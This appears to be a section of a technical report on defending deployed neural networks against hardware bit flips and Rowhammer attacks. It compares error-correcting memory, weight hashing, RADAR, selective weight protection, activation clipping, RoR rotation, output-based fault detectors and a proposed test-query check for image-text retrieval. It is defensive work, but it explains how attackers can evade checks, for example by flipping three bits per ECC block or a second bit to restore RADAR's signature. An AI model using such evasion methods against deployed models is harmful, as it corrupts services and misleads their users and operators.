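GRACE and other training methods are applied before a model is deployed. Whoever runs the finished model can also use memory that corrects flipped bits, compare the weights with a known good copy, change the model so that a flip does less harm, or monitor its outputs. Each of these methods takes extra memory or time, and none stops every fault.

### Error-correcting memory

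SECDED, the usual code in error-correcting memory, corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. It allows only certain combinations of data and check bits, and any two allowed combinations differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored block is still closer to the original than to any other allowed combination, so the memory can restore it. After two flips, the block may be equally close to several allowed combinations, so the memory can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can leave the block one bit away from a different allowed combination, and the memory may then change it to the wrong data without warning.

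On workstation graphics processors (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's A6000, error-correction check bits take up about 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, according to *GPUThor* (2026). *GPUHammer* (2025) found that error correction on an A6000 uses 6.5% of the memory and up to 12% of the memory bandwidth, and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Error correction is off by default on systems with this GPU.

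Both papers are about Rowhammer, an attack that reads one row of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips their bits. The 2025 attack produced the first such flips in this type of GPU memory, and turning on error correction stopped it, as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains. Error correction could also repair the flips that FlipLLM chose.

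Error correction now offers weaker protection. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, warned its members that GPUThor causes several bit flips at once and can overwhelm error correction. NVIDIA has updated its guidance in response. To corrupt a weight without being detected, an attacker needs at least three flips in one protected block, which holds at most 32 INT8 weights. Only one of the three has to harm the model, so the attacker can choose the other two for ease.

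On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, two flips are enough to cause an outage, because a detected double error stops every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. A search service would go down but would not return wrong results. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) studied two-bit faults in video generators because these are the smallest faults that SECDED can't correct. A GPU that stops on a detected error would not have produced the damaged videos, so those results apply where error correction is off or the system ignores its warnings.

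Error correction also doesn't protect against changes made through ordinary software, because the memory computes matching check bits for any new value a program writes. An attacker who controls the whole machine, or who publishes an altered copy of a model, therefore doesn't need to defeat the error-correcting code.

### Integrity checks

An integrity check compares the weights in memory with a record made when they were known to be good. The most thorough version uses a cryptographic hash, which condenses all the weights into a short string. Flipping any bit changes the string, and an attacker has no practical way to find different weights that produce the same one. Computing the hash requires reading every weight, so an operator would do it at intervals rather than before every query. With hourly checks, a fault that occurs at a random moment goes undetected for half an hour on average.

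Faster checks are less certain. RADAR divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each group, which it recomputes while the model runs. *Rotated Robustness* tested it on text-only language models with 512 weights in each group. The signatures added 0.049% to the storage. Reading a prompt took 2% to 5% longer, but the time to generate a token rose by 131% in the largest model and not at all in the smallest. An extra pass over the weights adds relatively little time when a model reads a long prompt, because the model uses each weight for thousands of tokens, but during generation it uses each weight for only one token per text. CLIP encodes a query in a single pass, but a short search query has few tokens, so a service would probably need to process queries in batches to keep the relative slowdown small.

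A two-bit signature can't distinguish all the possible changes to a group of 512 weights. In three models where one flip was enough to cause a collapse, an attacker who knew the scheme could flip a second bit in the same group to restore the signature, so the check passed even though the model still collapsed.

RADAR can also do damage when it raises an alarm, because it suppresses the corrupted group of weights instead of restoring their original values. In one test, each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, which would put at least one flip in about 71% of the groups. With RADAR, perplexity rose above 100 in all 1,000 trials on each of four models, compared with at most 3.4% of trials without any defence. Reloading the weights from a clean copy would avoid the problem.

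An integrity check detects changes only in the data it reads. If it reads the INT8 integers but not their scale factors, it will miss an attack on the scale factors such as Flip-S. The reference record must be stored where the attacker can't change it. It must also come from a trusted source, because a hash supplied with a tampered model will match that model.

### Protecting only the most sensitive weights

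In their August 2026 study of robot-control models, Gao and colleagues calculate that storing one check byte for every eight bytes of data would add about 0.9 GB to a model with 7 billion INT8 weights. Protecting only 3.1% of the weights this way would add about 27 MB, and they tested whether that could be enough.

These vision-language-action models were tested on robot control, not search or captioning. Gao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not change the protected weights, rather than building a particular check. They then reran the attack's search on the remaining weights, so the attack could adapt to the defence.

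The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task, with 30 attempts per result. The undamaged model succeeded 90% of the time.

| Protected weights | Share of weights | 3 flips | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| One early layer | 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| A random selection | 3.0% | 10% | not reported | not reported |

Protecting the right 3% of the weights helped a great deal, while protecting a random 3% hardly helped. The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 attempts (18 successes), with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%. There is no result for the unprotected model at 100 flips to compare it with, but that model had already failed every attempt at three flips.

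In a separate test, Gao and colleagues measured how far the flips moved the model's output from the correct action. Protecting only the output module, which holds 2.3% of the weights, did not help, because the attack moved to the early layer and still needed just three flips. Protecting both the output module and the early layer raised the number of flips needed to 100. Protecting the first six layers, which hold 20.6% of the weights, did no better.

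These results are for models that output their actions directly. π₀, another robot-control model, starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over ten steps. The bits that did the most damage when flipped were mostly in the last layer of the network that generates the actions. Protecting 14% of that network did not stop the attack, which switched to other weights. Even without protection, though, it took about 100 bit flips to make π₀ fail, and about 300 for a newer version.

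A developer would therefore have to find the sensitive layers separately for each model and task. Nobody appears to have done this for image-text retrieval. For captioning, if only the last two cross-attention layers were protected, BLADE would probably find other targets. Its main experiments were limited to those layers, but it scored higher on BLIP-base when it could use every linear layer.

Moving the weights around in memory has less overhead, but it does not detect or repair corrupted weights. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to work out a fixed arrangement, but that repeatedly moving gigabytes of weights uses a lot of memory bandwidth.

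### Limiting activation values

A different approach leaves the damaged weight in place and blocks the extreme values it produces. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) applied this to object-detection transformers. They ran undamaged models on sample images and recorded the lowest and highest value in each protected layer. In use, their method sets any value outside that range to zero, along with any infinite or undefined result.

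Earlier methods of this kind limited only the outputs of activation functions such as ReLU, so in transformers an error could still spread through attention. Global Clipper also limits the outputs of the linear layers in the attention blocks. Limiting two of the four layers in each block, those that produce the values and the final output, worked about as well as limiting all four.

The experiments used 32-bit floating-point models and flipped only sign and exponent bits. With the limits in place, a single flipped weight bit changed DINO-DETR's detections in fewer than about 3% of cases. In a version of the model trained on driving images, weight faults lowered average precision from 86.9 to 81.6, and the limits restored it. The method worked less well on a related model, Lite-DETR, until Sved and colleagues changed it to cap out-of-range values in the attention layers instead of setting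 them to zero.

Limits suit floating-point models because the worst bit flips produce enormous values. Coalson and colleagues found that, in one of the video generators they tested, faults that reached the top exponent bit lowered scores by 46.3% on average, compared with at most 3.4% for any other bit position. They also warn that limits can cut off legitimate values and need tuning for each architecture. This could matter for CLIP, whose users may search for images unlike any in the sample used to set the limits.

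An INT8 flip is harder to catch this way because it can't move a weight by more than 128 steps. Suppose a layer's outputs normally lie between −8 and 8, and a flip changes one output from 1.2 to 2.0. The check misses the error because 2.0 is well within the limits. Checking CLIP's final vector is even less useful. The model scales the vector to length one, so its numbers all lie between −1 and 1 even when it points in the wrong direction.

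### Spreading the effect of a flip

In the worst failures that *Rotated Robustness* traced, a damaged weight multiplied an unusually large activation. Its defence, RoR, spreads each large activation over many coordinates, so that no single weight multiplies all of it. Let X be a linear layer's inputs and W its weights. If Q is a rotation (or, more generally, any matrix with QQᵀ = I), then

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

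The layer's output is the same, but the computer now stores QᵀW and multiplies it by the rotated inputs. In two dimensions, one such Q turns the input (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Repeating this step on larger and larger groups of coordinates for d rounds spreads the value over 2^d coordinates, each with 2^(−d/2) of the original size.

In OPT-125M, nine rounds spread the outlier value of about 6 over 512 coordinates. Each coordinate then holds 6/√512, or about 0.27, which is close to the normal size of the outlier's neighbours. If a bit flip changes a stored weight by Δw, the error from that channel is now 0.27Δw instead of 6Δw.

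RoR requires no training. It runs the model on sample text to find the largest activation in each channel and mixes the channels with the largest values most thoroughly. It then rotates the weights once, rounds them to INT8, and rotates the activations each time the model runs.

Random faults are an easier test than adversarial ones. RADAR's failures came in trials that flipped about 15.5 million bits in Llama-2-7B. With RoR, perplexity stayed at or below 16 on all four models.

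RoR also made bit flips chosen by an attacker much less effective. Progressive bit search pushed the perplexity of eight undefended models above 100 with 2 to 18 flips. With RoR, OPT-125M passed that threshold at 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B at 99, while the other six models stayed below it for all 100 flips tested. The attacker could see the rotated weights and compute their gradients, but didn't know how the defence was configured. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B still scored close to its normal level on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

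Much of this benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, a rotation method designed for quantization, matched RoR against random faults and kept five of the eight models below the threshold for all 100 flips. RoR did better on the three smallest models. The choice of which channels a partial rotation mixes less also matters. When the channels were assigned at random, with the same amount of mixing, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000, compared with 5.3 for RoR.

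In another test, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. Reproducing a failure that had originally taken one bit flip required 1,906 flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. Breaking the models could take fewer flips, since an attacker could look for a different failure that is easier to cause in the rotated weights.

On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, RoR added 0.1% to 0.6% to storage, 5% to 14% to the time to process a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% to the time to generate a token. It protects only the INT8 weights of linear layers, leaving scale factors, normalization parameters, word embeddings and the stored rotation exposed.

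The paper leaves multimodal models to future work, because images and text may produce large activations in different channels. The identity above holds for any linear layer, so RoR should be possible in CLIP or BLIP, using both sample images and sample text to find the channels with large activations. It would still need a retrieval test, because errors much smaller than those that break a language model (perplexity above 100) can reorder search results.

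### Detecting faults from class scores

Running a model twice and comparing the answers reveals errors that affect only one run, but it misses a flipped bit in stored weights because both runs use the same damaged weight and give the same wrong answer. A detector that examines a single output can catch the flipped bit if damaged outputs look different from normal ones.

Reviriego and colleagues built such a detector for CLIP as an image classifier. They collected 10,000 sets of class scores from the undamaged model and 10,000 from runs in which a random bit flip had changed the predicted class. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, learned to tell them apart. The table shows how many of the harmful faults it caught when they allowed false alarms on 10% of normal runs:

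| CLIP image encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 95.3% |

The detector takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, while CLIP takes between 43 and 251 milliseconds, so nearly all the added time comes from repeating runs after false alarms. The detector works best with an accurate model. The undamaged ViT-L/14 usually gives one class a high score and the rest low ones. A fault tends to make this pattern messier, which is harder to detect in ResNet-50 because its normal scores are already messier.

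Search results may resemble the ResNet-50 case. Zhou and colleagues found that the top images for a query often have nearly equal scores even when nothing is wrong, so a detector trained on similarity scores would have less information for distinguishing faulty results from normal ones. The experiment also used random flips, whereas an attacker could search for flips that change the answer and keep the scores looking normal.

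The response to an alarm would have to change too. Reviriego and colleagues run the model again after an alarm, and if the detector raises a second one, they treat it as false and accept the answer. That makes sense for an error that disappears when the computer reloads the weights. But if the stored weights are damaged, the second run also raises an alarm, and the system accepts the wrong answer. A service with weights held in memory should respond to a second alarm by checking the weights against their hash.

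It could also track how often alarms occur. If 10% of normal queries cause a false alarm, a single alarm means very little. But if the rate rises from 10% to 30% and stays there, something has probably changed in the model or in what people are searching for.

### Detecting faults from the text

*Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Conde and colleagues, 2024) presents an error detector for models that write text. The detector uses only the finished output, so it works even when the operator has no access to the model's internal scores. It computes 16 features, such as the frequency of vowels, verbs and words with the same letter three times in a row, and passes them to a random forest.

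The check was tested on T5, which summarised news articles, and on OPUS-MT, which translated Chinese into English. On T5, it caught close to 90% of the faulty summaries, with false alarms on about 1% of the normal ones. Raising the detection rate to 95% increased the false alarm rate to around 20%. The check took 11 milliseconds per text, compared with 453 for T5 itself.

The results may overstate how well the detector would catch new faults. For each model, the faulty texts came from only 100 different bit flips, and Zhu and colleagues describe splitting the texts rather than the flips between training and testing. If texts from the same flip ended up in both sets, the detector could have learned to recognize that flip's particular output.

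Faults in these 32-bit models often produced strings of nonsense, which the features detect well, but the features don't measure meaning. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "I play basketball" and "I play melon", which have the same grammatical structure. Similarly, "a man riding a cow" has as many words, nouns and verbs as "a man riding a horse". It is also good English and would be true of a different photograph, so checking the text alone can't show that it is false.

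BLADE's captions would be particularly hard to detect because they are so fluent. Captions are also much shorter than news summaries, so one unusual word can change the letter and grammar frequencies considerably, which could cause more false alarms.

A check has to use the image to catch a fluent but false caption. An operator could use a separate contrastive model, with verified weights, to score each caption against its image, and flag low scores. This might catch a horse captioned as a cow, but it could easily miss a smaller error, such as two people captioned as one. The operator would need to test the check on captions from damaged models.

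### A check for a retrieval service

No published study appears to test an output check on image-text rankings. A retrieval service does have one advantage, because it can repeat a fixed query and compare the result with a stored one. The following procedure is a proposal based on that idea:

1. Verify the weights with a hash. Then encode a set of test texts and test images, and store their vectors.
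2. Search a fixed copy of the index with each one, and store the top results and their scores.
3. Repeat the encoding several times on the intact system to see how much the vectors vary through rounding alone, and set the alarm threshold just above that.
4. At regular intervals, encode the test set again and compare the new vectors and rankings with the stored ones.

The set needs images as well as texts, because a text query tests only the text encoder. A flip in a weight used in every query will usually move all the vectors slightly, so comparing vectors can reveal damage before any result changes. Overlap@10 or another measure of ranking stability then shows whether users would notice. Queries with narrow margins make the ranking comparison more sensitive.

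A small test set can miss a fault that affects few queries. If the fault visibly changes a share p of all queries, then M randomly chosen test queries will all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^M$$

| Share of queries affected | 100 test queries | 300 test queries | 3,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5.0% |

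If each query has a probability p of detecting a fault, the set needs about 3/p queries for a 95% chance of detection. Repeating the same 100 queries every hour doesn't raise that chance, because a fault that doesn't affect those queries the first time won't affect them later. Running a different 100 each hour from a stored pool of 3,000 would cover the pool in 30 hours.

Such rare failures are plausible in a text encoder because it stores a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. A flipped bit in the vector for "accordion" affects only queries that contain that token. If no test query contains it, the test will show no change in the output vectors or the rankings. A backdoor that responds only to a particular trigger would also pass if the test didn't include that trigger.

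Average scores can also hide damage. In the video-generation study, memory faults lowered overall scores by at most 3.7%, but 28% of the 150 post-fault videos that Coalson and colleagues examined had major changes or severe distortion. A retrieval check should therefore report the score for the worst query as well as the average.

Hashing the weights would catch the accordion fault, because the hash covers every stored bit. It would not catch a corrupted index or a faulty software update, but the test queries might. If the queries fail and the hash doesn't match, the operator should reload the weights. If the queries fail but the hash matches, the index and the software are the next places to look.
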